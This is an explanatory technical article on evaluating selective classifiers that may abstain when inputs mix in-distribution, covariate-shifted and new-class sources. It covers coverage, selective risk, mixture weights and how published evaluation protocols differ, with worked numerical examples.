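# Selective prediction under mixtures of distribution shifts: evaluating a classifier when inputs come from several sources at once

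## Background: classifiers that may abstain, and inputs from more than one source

A selective classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes and may decline to answer. It computes a confidence score for each input and answers only if the score is high enough. Otherwise it abstains, and the input usually goes to a person. This is useful when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, as in medical diagnosis. Testing a selective classifier is fairly simple if the inputs it receives in use resemble its training data, but often only some of them do.

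Suppose a classifier receives a microscope image of tissue and names one of a dozen diseases. Its developers trained it on labelled images from a few hospitals. In use, most of the images it receives look like the training images. Some show the same dozen diseases but come from a hospital with another scanner or other stains, so the colours and sharpness differ. A few show a disease outside the dozen, so any name the classifier gives them will be wrong.

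A change of hospital alone can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. For *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image model to detect tumour in small patches of lymph-node tissue. The model was right on 93.2% of new patches from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but on only 70.3% of patches from a new hospital. Later work gives reason to be cautious about relying on abstention to remedy this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested selective classifiers on the same tissue images and on an artificial dataset distorted by increasing amounts. As the shift grew, the classifiers, which the paper describes as "over-confidently wrong", fell further short of an ideal one that abstains on its errors first.

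Each stream of images in the example is a source: a distribution from which inputs come. The share of all inputs that comes from a source is its mixture weight, and the weights sum to one. With three sources the inputs as a whole follow the distribution

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃,

which is also how Koh and colleagues write down their test data. Inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution.

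### From logits to a decision

A classifier assigns each input x to one of K known classes. If it is a neural network, its last layer produces K numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For three classes with logits 3, 1 and 0, the softmax values are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The softmax formula does not ensure that a classifier is right on 84% of the inputs where its top value is 0.84, even though these values look like probabilities. It also has no value for "none of these", so the values for an image of an unknown disease still sum to one across the known classes, and one of them may well be close to one.

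The most common confidence score is the largest softmax value, here 0.844. Another is the gap between the two largest logits, here 2. For any score s(x), the selective classifier answers when s(x) ≥ t, where t is a threshold.

### Coverage, selective risk and a curve

Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers. Write g(x) = 1 if the classifier answers x and 0 if it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

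coverage = E[g(x)], selective risk = E[ℓ · g(x)] / E[g(x)],

where E is the average over the inputs. These are in essence the definitions that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave for a single distribution. With several sources the average runs over the whole mixture, and so both numbers depend on the weights.

Here are ten images for the disease classifier, in order of score. The last three columns in each row show what happens if the classifier answers for that image and every image above it.

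| Image | Source | Score | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | like the training images | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | like the training images | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | unknown disease | 0.93 | wrong | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | like the training images | 0.90 | right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | another hospital | 0.85 | right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
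| 6 | like the training images | 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | like the training images | 0.72 | right | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | another hospital | 0.65 | wrong | 80% | 3 | 38% |
| 9 | like the training images | 0.55 | right | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | unknown disease | 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.85, the classifier classifies five of the ten images and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. At a threshold of 0.70, it classifies seven and gets two wrong, so selective risk rises to 29%. If it never abstains, selective risk equals its error rate on all ten images, which is 40%.

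Selective risk plotted against coverage, as the threshold moves, is the risk-coverage curve. Lower is better. Only the order of the scores matters: squaring all ten would change the thresholds but leave the curve alone. Nor does a stricter threshold always lower the risk. Going from 50% coverage to 30% raises it from 20% to 33%, because image 3 is a wrong answer with a very high score. A perfect order would put the six right answers first, and the risk would then stay at zero up to 60% coverage. (The area under the curve, AURC, is the usual one-number summary.)

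### Three kinds of error

The four errors in the table do not have the same cause. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, sort errors by the input on which they occur:

- Errors on in-distribution inputs, such as image 6. Every imperfect classifier makes these, even if nothing about the world has changed since training.
- Errors on covariate-shifted inputs, such as image 8. The input looks different from the training data but still belongs to a known class, so the classifier can be right, as it is on image 5.
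- Errors on new-class inputs, such as images 3 and 10. The true class is not among the known ones, so every answer is wrong.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a model that learned to recognize cats from photographs and then receives paintings of cats. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier that tells apes from bears. The paper treats an ape of a breed missing from the training data as covariate shift, because it is still an ape. A meerkat and a photograph of a house number both belong to new classes, but the house number is much further from anything the classifier learned.

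Liang and colleagues call inputs from new classes "label-shifted", while Heng and Soh use the term "semantic shift". Elsewhere in statistics, "label shift" instead means that the known classes have changed in frequency.

The distinction matters because the right policy differs. Abstaining on every new-class input loses no correct answers, but abstaining on every covariate-shifted input can lose many. At the unfamiliar hospital in the WILDS experiment, the model was still right about seven times in ten. Real test sets don't fit the definitions perfectly, and Liang and colleagues warn that a trained classifier does not always err on images that a benchmark assigns to new classes.

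### What counts as success

Researchers in three fields work on confidence scores with the same stated goal of detecting a classifier's mistakes, but they measure different things.

Failure prediction means judging whether a classifier's answer to a given input is right, usually for in-distribution inputs only. A common measure is the failure AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means judging whether an input is in-distribution. Its AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, regardless of whether the classifier was right about either. Selective classification is evaluated by how many errors remain among the classifier's answers at each level of coverage.

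The ten images give a different AUROC for each question. On the six images that resemble the training data, the one wrong answer scores below three of the five right ones, so the failure AUROC is 0.60. Over all ten images, 17 of 24 pairs are ordered correctly, for a failure AUROC of 0.71. For OOD detection, which compares the six familiar images with the two images of unknown diseases, 8 of 12 pairs are ordered correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67. The OOD figure rises with each unknown-disease image that image 6 outscores, even though image 6 is misdiagnosed.

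Jaeger and colleagues explain the difference in terms of labels. Someone who wants to catch mistakes should test a score against a "failure label", which records whether the classifier was wrong. Researchers evaluating OOD detection instead test it against an "outlier label", which records where the input came from. The two labels agree for new classes, but under covariate shift the outlier label is partly subjective, since nobody can say exactly how different a scanner has to be before its images count as outliers.

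Suppose someone adds a perfect OOD detector to the disease classifier. The detector removes images 3 and 10. The classifier answers the other eight and gets images 6 and 8 wrong, a selective risk of 25%. If the detector also treats the other hospital's images as outliers, it removes images 5 and 8 as well. The classifier then makes one error in six answers, a risk of 17% at 60% coverage, but the detector has discarded image 5, which the classifier would have diagnosed correctly. At the same coverage, a score that ranked the errors perfectly would leave none. Improving the detector cannot close this gap, because image 6 is in-distribution.

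A score that is better at detecting OOD inputs can be worse for selective prediction. Liang and colleagues took EVA, an image model that is right on more than 88% of the standard ImageNet test photographs, and mixed those photographs with images of classes outside ImageNet. They compared the logit gap with ViM, a score designed for OOD detection. ViM was far better at telling the two groups of images apart, with an AUROC of 0.944 against 0.765, but worse at separating EVA's right answers from its wrong ones. As the threshold became stricter, the selective risk rose with ViM and fell with the logit gap.

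The conflict persists. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same small network twice on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in a hundred classes. They trained it once in the ordinary way and once with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. CutMix made the network better at recognising handwritten digits as foreign, but worsened its risk-coverage curve on ordinary test photographs.

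Jaeger and colleagues point out that failure AUROC, the measure used in failure prediction, does not account for how many mistakes the classifier makes. If the classifier in the table got image 9 wrong instead of right, the failure AUROC over all ten images would rise from 0.71 to 0.84, because the image's low score of 0.55 makes the new error easy to spot. Selective risk would not improve at any coverage, and at full coverage it would rise from 40% to 50%. This is a good reason to judge the classifier and its score together, as selective classification does by construction.

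### How the field got here

C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may abstain in 1957 and again in 1970. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for rejecting inputs and worked out how the error rate and the reject rate depend on each other. In the version that Liang and colleagues give, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a smaller loss ε. The best policy is to answer exactly when the probability of being wrong is below ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, the system should answer whenever its chance of error is under 10%. This rule needs the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice, so systems use confidence scores instead.

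El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the subject its present name and framed it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. They asked what a learner can guarantee from a finite training sample when at least one of the classifiers it can choose from fits the data perfectly. One strategy is to answer only where all the classifiers that fit the training data agree. This strategy never errs, and if the set of classifiers is finite, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks roughly as one over the number of training examples. If the set is infinite, the guarantee on coverage can fail. With linear classifiers, for example, there are distributions on which a learner can avoid all errors only by rejecting every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, then applied the reject option to deep networks. The user chooses a tolerable risk, and the method sets a threshold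 so that the classifier abstains often enough to stay within that risk with high probability. The guarantee holds for future inputs from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold.

Later work has addressed that condition. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from the separate fields on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. Liang and colleagues pooled in-distribution, covariate-shifted and new-class images in one test set and drew a single risk-coverage curve for all of them. But Heng and Soh still found in 2025 that most evaluations of selective classifiers use unshifted data, and Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most work treats OOD detection and failure prediction as separate problems.

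### One threshold for every source

A deployed classifier receives images without source labels, so one threshold on one score has to handle images from every source. If the sources were known, the hospital could set a strict threshold for the new scanner and a looser one for its own, and refuse all images of unknown diseases. Li and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough and propose two scores, each with its own threshold. Their method still applies the same pair of thresholds to every image, whatever its source.

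Inputs from all sources are therefore ranked together by score, and the selective risk at a given threshold depends on the mix of sources. At a threshold of 0.85, the classifier in the table gives four right answers and one wrong one. If three times as many images of unknown diseases arrived, with the same scores, the same threshold would give four right answers and three wrong ones. The selective risk would rise from 20% to 43% with no change in the classifier.

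## Choosing the sources, their weights and what counts as an error

Anyone who tests a selective classifier on a mixture has to decide which sources to include, how much weight to give each one and which answers count as errors. Published studies make these choices differently, often without giving a reason, and the choices can determine which of two confidence scores performs better.

### Which shifts to include

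Jaeger and colleagues object to testing OOD detection only on new classes and to testing selective classification without shift. They think it unrealistic to assume that new classes cause all of a classifier's failures under shift, and they note that robustness research has already produced many datasets with realistic covariate shifts. Their benchmark includes tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, wildlife photographs from unfamiliar sites, fifteen kinds of image corruption at five intensities, and new classes both near to and far from the training data.

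Heng and Soh concentrate on covariate shift, partly because OOD research has already studied new classes thoroughly. Their other reason is that vision-language models match an image against a list of class names that the user can change. If the list is long and easy to extend, most of the remaining shifts are changes in how the inputs look. This second argument works only when somebody knows which names to add. The disease classifier has a fixed list of a dozen diseases, and the hospital cannot add one it has not thought of.

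Li and colleagues do the reverse, testing known classes together with new ones and leaving out covariate shift. They also separate near sources of new classes from far ones. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the near sources are other collections of small photographs, and the far ones include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The split is worth copying because they find that adding an OOD score helps a good deal with far inputs but very little with near ones.

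Naming a source does not fully specify it, since "blurred images" could mean slightly soft or unrecognisable ones. Liang and colleagues use corrupted images at the middle level of a five-step severity scale, while Jaeger and colleagues average over all five levels. Liang and colleagues also assume that an earlier step has removed stray inputs that follow no statistical pattern. They exclude these inputs because coverage and selective risk are averages over a distribution, and such inputs do not belong to one.

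A test source should also differ from anything the developers used to build or tune the confidence score. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) did this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a model to answer questions about short passages from one dataset, SQuAD, and collected five other question datasets. In each experiment, the developer could use 2,000 questions from one of the five, and the test used a different one of the five. They averaged the results over all 20 such pairs.

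Part of the medical image classifier in *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) learns to recognise foreign inputs from everyday photographs. The most distant test source also consists of everyday photographs, though from another collection, and the system detects them almost perfectly. Its AUROC for OOD detection stays below 0.85 on disease and tissue classes held back from the classifier's own datasets, and this result is a better guide to how well it would detect a disease nobody anticipated.

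### Why testing in pairs is not enough

A common shortcut is to test each shifted source separately alongside in-distribution data. Heng and Soh do this with six shifted versions of ImageNet and then average the results. This average does not measure performance on a single stream containing all six shifts, because images from different shifted sources are never ranked against each other.

A classifier's scores can rank right answers above wrong ones under each shift separately but fail to do so when the shifts are mixed. Suppose the disease classifier is right on an ordinary image with a score of 0.9 and on a blurred image with a score of 0.5. It is wrong on another blurred image, which scores 0.3, and on an image of an unknown disease, which scores 0.6. Among the ordinary and blurred images, both right answers score above the wrong one. The ordinary image also scores above the unknown disease.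 When all four are combined, however, the unknown disease scores above the correctly classified blurred image. At 50% coverage, the selective risk is then 50%, although a perfect order would give zero.

Tests in pairs are still useful for finding out which source causes the trouble. Liang and colleagues run both kinds on ImageNet.

### Weights that nobody chose

If an evaluator pools several datasets, the number of images in each determines its weight. The ImageNet test of Liang and colleagues has 50,000 ordinary photographs, 950,000 corrupted ones and 17,256 of new classes. The table gives the resulting shares and the AURC that Liang and colleagues report for the logit gap.

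| Test | Ordinary | Corrupted | New classes | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 100% | – | – | 0.024 |
| With corrupted images | 5.0% | 95.0% | – | 0.048 |
| With new classes | 74.3% | – | 25.7% | 0.117 |
| All three | 4.9% | 93.4% | 1.7% | 0.054 |

Liang and colleagues describe no reweighting in setting up the test, and their results fit simple pooling. They rule out equal thirds. If new classes made up a third of the inputs, at least a third of the answers would be wrong at full coverage. Even a score that put every right answer first would then have an AURC of at least

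1/3 + (2/3) · ln(2/3) ≈ 0.063,

which is already higher than the 0.054 they report.

Between the last two rows of the table, the AURC falls by more than half because the fourth test adds 950,000 corrupted images to the third. The classifier handles new classes no better, but they now make up a tiny share of the average. The best score also changes, since a nearest-neighbour score beats the logit gap in the third test and loses to it in the fourth. A reader can learn very little about new classes from the fourth row alone, although that test contains every kind of input and could be mistaken for the most demanding of the set.

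A 1.7% share of new classes could be about right for some real use, but here it results from how the benchmark was built. The 950,000 corrupted images are the same 50,000 photographs in 19 versions, one for each kind of corruption. With five kinds instead of 19, the share of new classes would have been 5.4%. The repetition also means that a photograph that is hard for the classifier can count up to 20 times.

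The same thing happens in the other tests by Liang and colleagues. Their wildlife test has 8,154 photographs from familiar sites and 42,791 from unfamiliar ones, so pooling gives the unfamiliar sites 84% of the weight. Their product-review test has 46,950 reviews by familiar users and 100,050 by unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar users get 68% of the weight.

Readers can sometimes infer unreported weights from the results. In one experiment, Li and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 photographs with handwritten digits and reported the F1 score, which under their definitions equals 2R / (A + N), where R is the number of right answers, A the number of answers and N the number of in-distribution inputs. With the best threshold on the largest softmax value, the F1 score was 0.272. One of the available thresholds accepts every input, so answering everything cannot give a higher score than that. Since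 their standard network is right on about 77% of the photographs, the test must have had at least three and a half digits for every photograph. This high proportion of digits accounts for much of the low F1 score.

### Equal shares and expected shares

The usual alternative is to give each source an equal share. Kamath and colleagues test on 4,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from another dataset, to imitate users who only sometimes ask the kind of question the model was trained on. Anudeep and Sundaresan also draw equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images for their risk-coverage curves.

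Sampling equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images makes results from different datasets easier to compare. The colorectal tissue test in *MARVEL* has 20,748 in-distribution images. Its OOD sources include lung tissue with a different stain, with 1,695 images, and cervical cells, with 49,260. If each source were simply pooled with the in-distribution images, lung tissue would make up 8% of its test and cervical cells 70% of theirs, so the two curves would differ even if the classifier treated both sources alike. Equal sampling removes that difference, but the test with lung tissue can then use only 1,695 of the in-distribution images. Weighting the results, which the next section explains, gives the same balance and keeps every image.

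The choice of equal shares affects the results, though, because the mixture limits the coverage a model can reach. The model of Kamath and colleagues is right on 81% of SQuAD questions and on an average of 39% across the five other datasets, so in an equal mixture it is right on 60%. A user who accepts errors on 20% of the answered questions can therefore get at most 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% coverage, even if the score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If nine questions in ten came from SQuAD, the model would be right on 77%, and the maximum coverage would rise to 96%. The goal of 90% coverage, which is impossible in the equal mixture, would then be possible but still difficult.

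Only the shares expected in use give the selective risk that users will face, but these shares are often unknown. A hospital can count how many images come from each scanner. Estimating the share of images that show unknown diseases is harder, because the hospital has to find and label them first, and the share may change by next year. Equal shares are at least a transparent convention, and they may be adequate for comparing two scores in a publication. For deciding whether to deploy a classifier, they are a poor substitute for a rough estimate of the expected shares.

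It therefore makes sense to report results for several sets of weights. Kamath and colleagues did this for one comparison, varying the share of SQuAD questions from 100% to 0%. The advantage of their trained confidence score over the largest softmax probability was close to zero at both ends and greatest in between. They changed the mix in the score's training data along with the test mix, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the test weights, but it does show that the result at one ratio is a poor guide to the result at another.

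### Which answers count as wrong

Any answer to an input from a new class normally counts as an error. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that a system has failed once it accepts a prediction on an OOD input. How to score answers to covariate-shifted inputs is more debatable.

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a system should reject exactly the inputs that the deployed classifier gets wrong, whatever their source. Whether to reject an input then depends on the classifier. For example, a system with a robust classifier may need to accept a sketch of a dog that a system with a weak one should reject.

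Averly and Chao mainly argue that this settles an old disagreement between researchers who want a detector to reject every covariate-shifted input and those who want it to accept them all. They point out that rejecting them all would be right if the classifier failed on every shifted input, and accepting them all would be right if it never failed. Real classifiers fail on some shifted inputs but not all. For example, the model of Kamath and colleagues answers 40% to 50% of the questions correctly on most of the unfamiliar datasets.

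This rule makes classifiers harder to compare. If the set of inputs to reject depends on the classifier, two classifiers are tested on different tasks, and errors that are easy to spot can again inflate the weaker one's score. Liang and colleagues deal with this by keeping the classifier fixed whenever they compare scores.

It is also unclear whether a right answer always deserves acceptance. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset on which their system had abstained although the model's answer was right. In 65 of them, the passage contained only one phrase that could plausibly be the answer, which suggests that the model had guessed. Under Averly and Chao's rule, the low confidence on these questions is a mistake. Kamath and colleagues consider it justified, and their view has merit for a system that has to work on future questions.

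The labels can be wrong too. Kamath and colleagues also sampled 100 of the most confident "errors" on another dataset, TriviaQA. In 62 of them, the model had given a valid alternative answer or a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the reference. Image benchmarks have a similar problem when a photograph from a supposedly new class shows something from one of the classifier's training classes. Li and colleagues removed 2,502 overlapping images from their near sources for CIFAR-100 and 1,305 from the far ones. Without that step, the evaluation would count a correct answer on such an image as an error and penalize a good confidence score for ranking it highly.

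When Jaeger and colleagues test on new classes, they also remove the in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Standard OOD tests reward a score for accepting those inputs, as with image 6 in the earlier table. Penalising the score for accepting them would be fairer, but Jaeger and colleagues want this test to measure only new-class errors. Removing the inputs is reasonable for a diagnostic test, but users cannot remove the classifier's ordinary errors in advance, so the result is not a selective risk that any user would experience. Removing them also favours scores designed for OOD detection, which often rank those errors poorly.

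### Coverage of what?

Suppose 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 1,000 new-class inputs arrive. The classifier answers 800 of the in-distribution inputs and gets 40 of them wrong. It would have been wrong on 60 of the 200 in-distribution inputs on which it abstains. It answers 200 of the new-class inputs, all wrongly. The figures for these same decisions differ considerably depending on how one counts.

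| Way of counting | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 / 2,000 = 50% | 240 / 1,000 = 24% |
| Coverage over in-distribution inputs only | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 240 / 1,000 = 24% |
| In-distribution errors removed first | 960 / 1,900 = 51% | 200 / 960 = 21% |
| New-class inputs ignored | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

Li and colleagues use the counting method in the second row. They calculate coverage over in-distribution inputs only, but still count every answered new-class input as an error. Their definition of coverage agrees with the ordinary one when a test contains no OOD inputs. It also measures how often the classifier helps with the inputs it was built for, which users care about. A system that correctly refuses all 1,000 new-class inputs can still reach 100% coverage. If coverage were calculated over all inputs, those correct refusals would lower it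 to at most 50%.

Coverage over all inputs is more useful for planning how much work people will have to do. In the example, the classifier abstains on 1,000 inputs that people then have to handle, which can't be seen from the 80% coverage over in-distribution inputs. Suppose four times as many new-class inputs arrive and the classifier still answers a fifth of them. It now answers 1,600 of 5,000 inputs, so coverage over all inputs falls from 50% to 32%, while coverage over in-distribution inputs stays at 80%. The selective risk rises to 840 / 1,600, or about 53%, under either definition.

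The two definitions of coverage also make risk-coverage curves end differently. If coverage is the fraction of all inputs answered, full coverage means answering everything, and the curves for all confidence scores end at the same selective risk. If it is the fraction of in-distribution inputs answered, the curve ends when the threshold is low enough to answer all of them. New-class inputs that score below that threshold remain unanswered, so the final risk depends on the confidence score used. AURC values computed under the two definitions are therefore not comparable. Li and colleagues do not test covariate-shifted inputs, which leaves open how the second definition should count them. Because the classifier can be right about these inputs, the natural extension is to divide by all inputs from known classes.

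Coverage over in-distribution samples is easy to confuse with coverage over all samples. Anudeep and Sundaresan first describe coverage as the proportion of in-distribution samples retained, and then as the fraction of samples for which the model makes a prediction. Only the second definition fits their equal mixture of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, where a coverage of 0.5 can mean that the model has answered every in-distribution image and no others. They add that zero risk up to that point indicates perfect separation of the two groups. It also requires the classifier to make no errors on the in-distribution images, because even a perfect detector would not remove those errors.

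### The protocols compared

| Study | What the test contains | Answer to a new-class input | Coverage is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | SQuAD and one other dataset, half and half; ratio varied once | does not arise, since every question has an answer | all inputs |
| Jaeger and colleagues, new-class test | new classes and correctly classified in-distribution inputs | error | the inputs left after removal |
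| Liang and colleagues | ordinary, corrupted and new-class images, in four combinations; shares follow dataset sizes | error | all inputs |
| Heng and Soh, main tests | in-distribution data and one covariate shift at a time | does not arise | all inputs |
| Li and colleagues | in-distribution data and near or far new classes | error | in-distribution inputs |
| Anudeep and Sundaresan | in-distribution and OOD images in equal numbers | error | all inputs, as they read the curve |
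| Averly and Chao | all three kinds of input, with separate results for each | error | not used |

A score that detects unfamiliar inputs well has an advantage in the tests of Li and colleagues and of Anudeep and Sundaresan, where rejecting such inputs is mostly the right policy. Rejecting them reduces coverage in the tests of Kamath and colleagues and of Heng and Soh, because many unfamiliar inputs there have right answers. Anyone who claims that one score beats another should therefore name the protocol, and readers should check that it resembles the intended use.

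None of these studies tests all three kinds of input with weights taken from a real deployment. Averly and Chao's way of reporting comes closest to making that possible. They set one threshold, at which the system accepts 95% of the in-distribution inputs that the classifier gets right. They then report separately how many in-distribution errors and new-class inputs pass that threshold, and how well it separates right from wrong answers under covariate shift. This requires no weights, but it covers only one threshold and doesn't show how often users will meet a wrong answer. A hospital that has the acceptance and error rates for each source can calculate that using its own mix of inputs, and update the mix when a new scanner arrives.

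## Computing selective risk and coverage with chosen weights

Two rates per source are enough to compute coverage and selective risk for any mix of those sources. Fix a threshold t. For source k, let cₖ(t) be the share of its inputs that the classifier answers, and eₖ(t) the share that it answers wrongly. Let πₖ be the source's mixture weight. An average over a mixture is the weighted average of the averages over its sources, so coverage is

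C(t) = Σₖ πₖ cₖ(t).

In the same way, wrong answers make up a share Σₖ πₖ eₖ(t) of all inputs. Dividing them by all the answers gives the selective risk:

R(t) = Σₖ πₖ eₖ(t) / C(t).

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) defines selective risk this way for two sources, the training distribution and new classes.

The selective risk on source k alone is rₖ = eₖ / cₖ. Substituting eₖ = cₖ rₖ into the formula gives

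R = Σₖ (πₖ cₖ / C) · rₖ.

So R is the average of the risks on the separate sources, weighted by πₖ cₖ / C, the share of answers that go to source k. Suppose half of all images are ordinary and half are blurred, and the classifier answers 90% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the blurred ones. Three quarters of its answers are then on ordinary images. If 2% of its answers on ordinary images and 20% of its answers on blurred images are wrong, the selective risk is 6.5%. Averaging with the mixture weights would give 11%.

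How much a source counts toward selective risk therefore depends on both the score and the mix. Blurred images, for example, can make up very different shares of the answered inputs under two scores evaluated on the same test set.

The selective risk can therefore also fall while the classifier gets worse on one source. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, computed accuracy and coverage for separate groups in five datasets. In CelebA, a set of photographs, the model had to recognise hair colour, and the groups were defined by hair colour and gender. As the threshold rose, accuracy on the answered photographs improved on average but fell in the worst group. In another dataset, where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lowering overall coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in every group,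 but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, compared with 77% to 95% in the second worst. Reporting cₖ and rₖ beside R lets readers see such differences.

### The two-source example

Suppose sources A and B each supply half of the inputs. The classifier is right on 90% of inputs from A and 50% of inputs from B. Within each source, every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one, but every input from B has a higher score than every input from A.

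| Inputs that the classifier answers | Share of A | Share of B | Coverage | Selective risk | Share of answers that go to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B where it is right | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| All of B | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All of B, and A where it is right | 90% | 100% | 95% | 26.3% | 52.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 50% |

The score fails at 50% coverage because it ranks wrong answers on B above right answers on A. Raising the threshold from the value in the third row to the value in the second leaves the risk on B at 50% but nearly doubles the risk on the mixture, because the classifier then answers only inputs from B.

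The formula requires every cₖ and eₖ to come from the same threshold. Averaging the sources' risk-coverage curves at equal coverage would instead describe a system that knows each input's source and sets a separate threshold for each source. At 50% coverage, A and B each have a selective risk of zero on their own, so the average is zero, but the mixture has a selective risk of 50% at the same coverage.

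If A instead supplies 90% of the inputs, coverage at the threshold in the third row becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 91%, and selective risk falls to 0.05 / 0.91 = 5.5%. With these weights, coverage in the second row falls to 10%, but the risk stays at 50%, as it would with any positive weights, because the classifier answers only inputs from B.

In the first two rows the classifier answers no inputs from A, so the risk on A is zero divided by zero. Papers handle this case differently. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, leaves the risk undefined and warns against replacing it with zero. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* sets the accuracy to zero, which is equivalent to a risk of 100%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, set the risk to infinity so that a system cannot pass a safety test by abstaining on everything. The choice does not affect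 the mixture's risk, because cₖ and eₖ are both zero and the source drops out of both sums. In a table that lists sources separately, "undefined" is the clearest entry.

### Weights are different from costs

Some definitions of selective risk also assign a weight to each kind of error. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, test on equal numbers of in-distribution and new-class images. In their main experiments, a wrong answer to an in-distribution image has an error weight of 0.25, and any answer to a new-class image has an error weight of 0.75. They divide the sum of these weights by the number of answers. Xia and Bouganis use error weights β and 1 − β in the same way.

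A cost changes only the numerator of R, while a mixture weight changes both the numerator and the denominator. In the earlier case of 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 new-class inputs, the selective risk was 24%, from 40 ordinary errors and 200 new-class errors in 1,000 answers. With costs of 0.25 and 0.75, R becomes (10 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.16. This is lower than 24% because both costs are below one, even though a new-class error counts three times as much as an ordinary one. If there were three times as many new-class inputs instead, there would be 640 errors in 1,400 answers, a selective risk of 46%.

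A risk that includes costs is therefore not an error rate, and readers should not compare it with one. Xia and Bouganis point out that users can choose the cost freely, but they don't control the mix that the weights represent and usually know little about it.

### Drawing the weighted curve

One way to study several mixes is to sample a test set for each. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* does this for a model that answers questions about images: the 2023 paper varies the share of in-distribution data and evaluates the model on each mixture. Weighting the inputs of a single test set estimates the same curves without discarding any data. The procedure has four steps:

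1. Give each input from source k the weight πₖ / nₖ, where nₖ is the number of test inputs from that source. The weights of its inputs then sum to πₖ, and all the weights together sum to one.
2. Sort the inputs of all sources together by score, highest first.
3. Go down the list and keep two running totals, one of the weight of all inputs so far and one of the weight of the wrong answers among them.
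4. After the last input with a given score, record a point on the curve. The first total is the coverage, and the second divided by the first is the selective risk.

In the earlier example with ten images, the hospital might expect 80% of the images its disease classifier receives to resemble the training images, 15% to come from another hospital and 5% to show unknown diseases. Each of the six familiar images would then have a weight of 0.80 / 6 = 0.133, each of the two from the other hospital 0.15 / 2 = 0.075, and each of the two showing an unknown disease 0.05 / 2 = 0.025.

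| Image | Weight | Answer | Coverage | Weight of wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | right | 13.3% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.133 | right | 26.7% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.025 | wrong | 29.2% | 0.025 | 8.6% |
| 4 | 0.133 | right | 42.5% | 0.025 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.075 | right | 50.0% | 0.025 | 5.0% |
| 6 | 0.133 | wrong | 63.3% | 0.158 | 25.0% |
| 7 | 0.133 | right | 76.7% | 0.158 | 20.7% |
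| 8 | 0.075 | wrong | 84.2% | 0.233 | 27.7% |
| 9 | 0.133 | right | 97.5% | 0.233 | 23.9% |
| 10 | 0.025 | wrong | 100% | 0.258 | 25.8% |

After image 5, coverage is 50%, as it was without weights, but selective risk is 5% instead of 20% because the confident error on an unknown disease now has little weight. The ordinary error on image 6 has more than five times that weight and raises the risk from 5% to 25%.

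Step 4 treats tied scores as a block, and ties are common. Half-precision arithmetic, for example, rounds every softmax value above about 0.9998 to exactly 1. Suppose 100 inputs share the highest score and the classifier is wrong on ten of them. If the right answers come first in the list, the curve shows zero risk for the first 90 inputs, but if the wrong ones come first, it starts at 100%. This is especially a problem for pooled test sets, because many sorting routines leave tied inputs in their original order. If a file lists ordinary images before new-class ones, the ordinary images come first in every tie and the curve looks too good.

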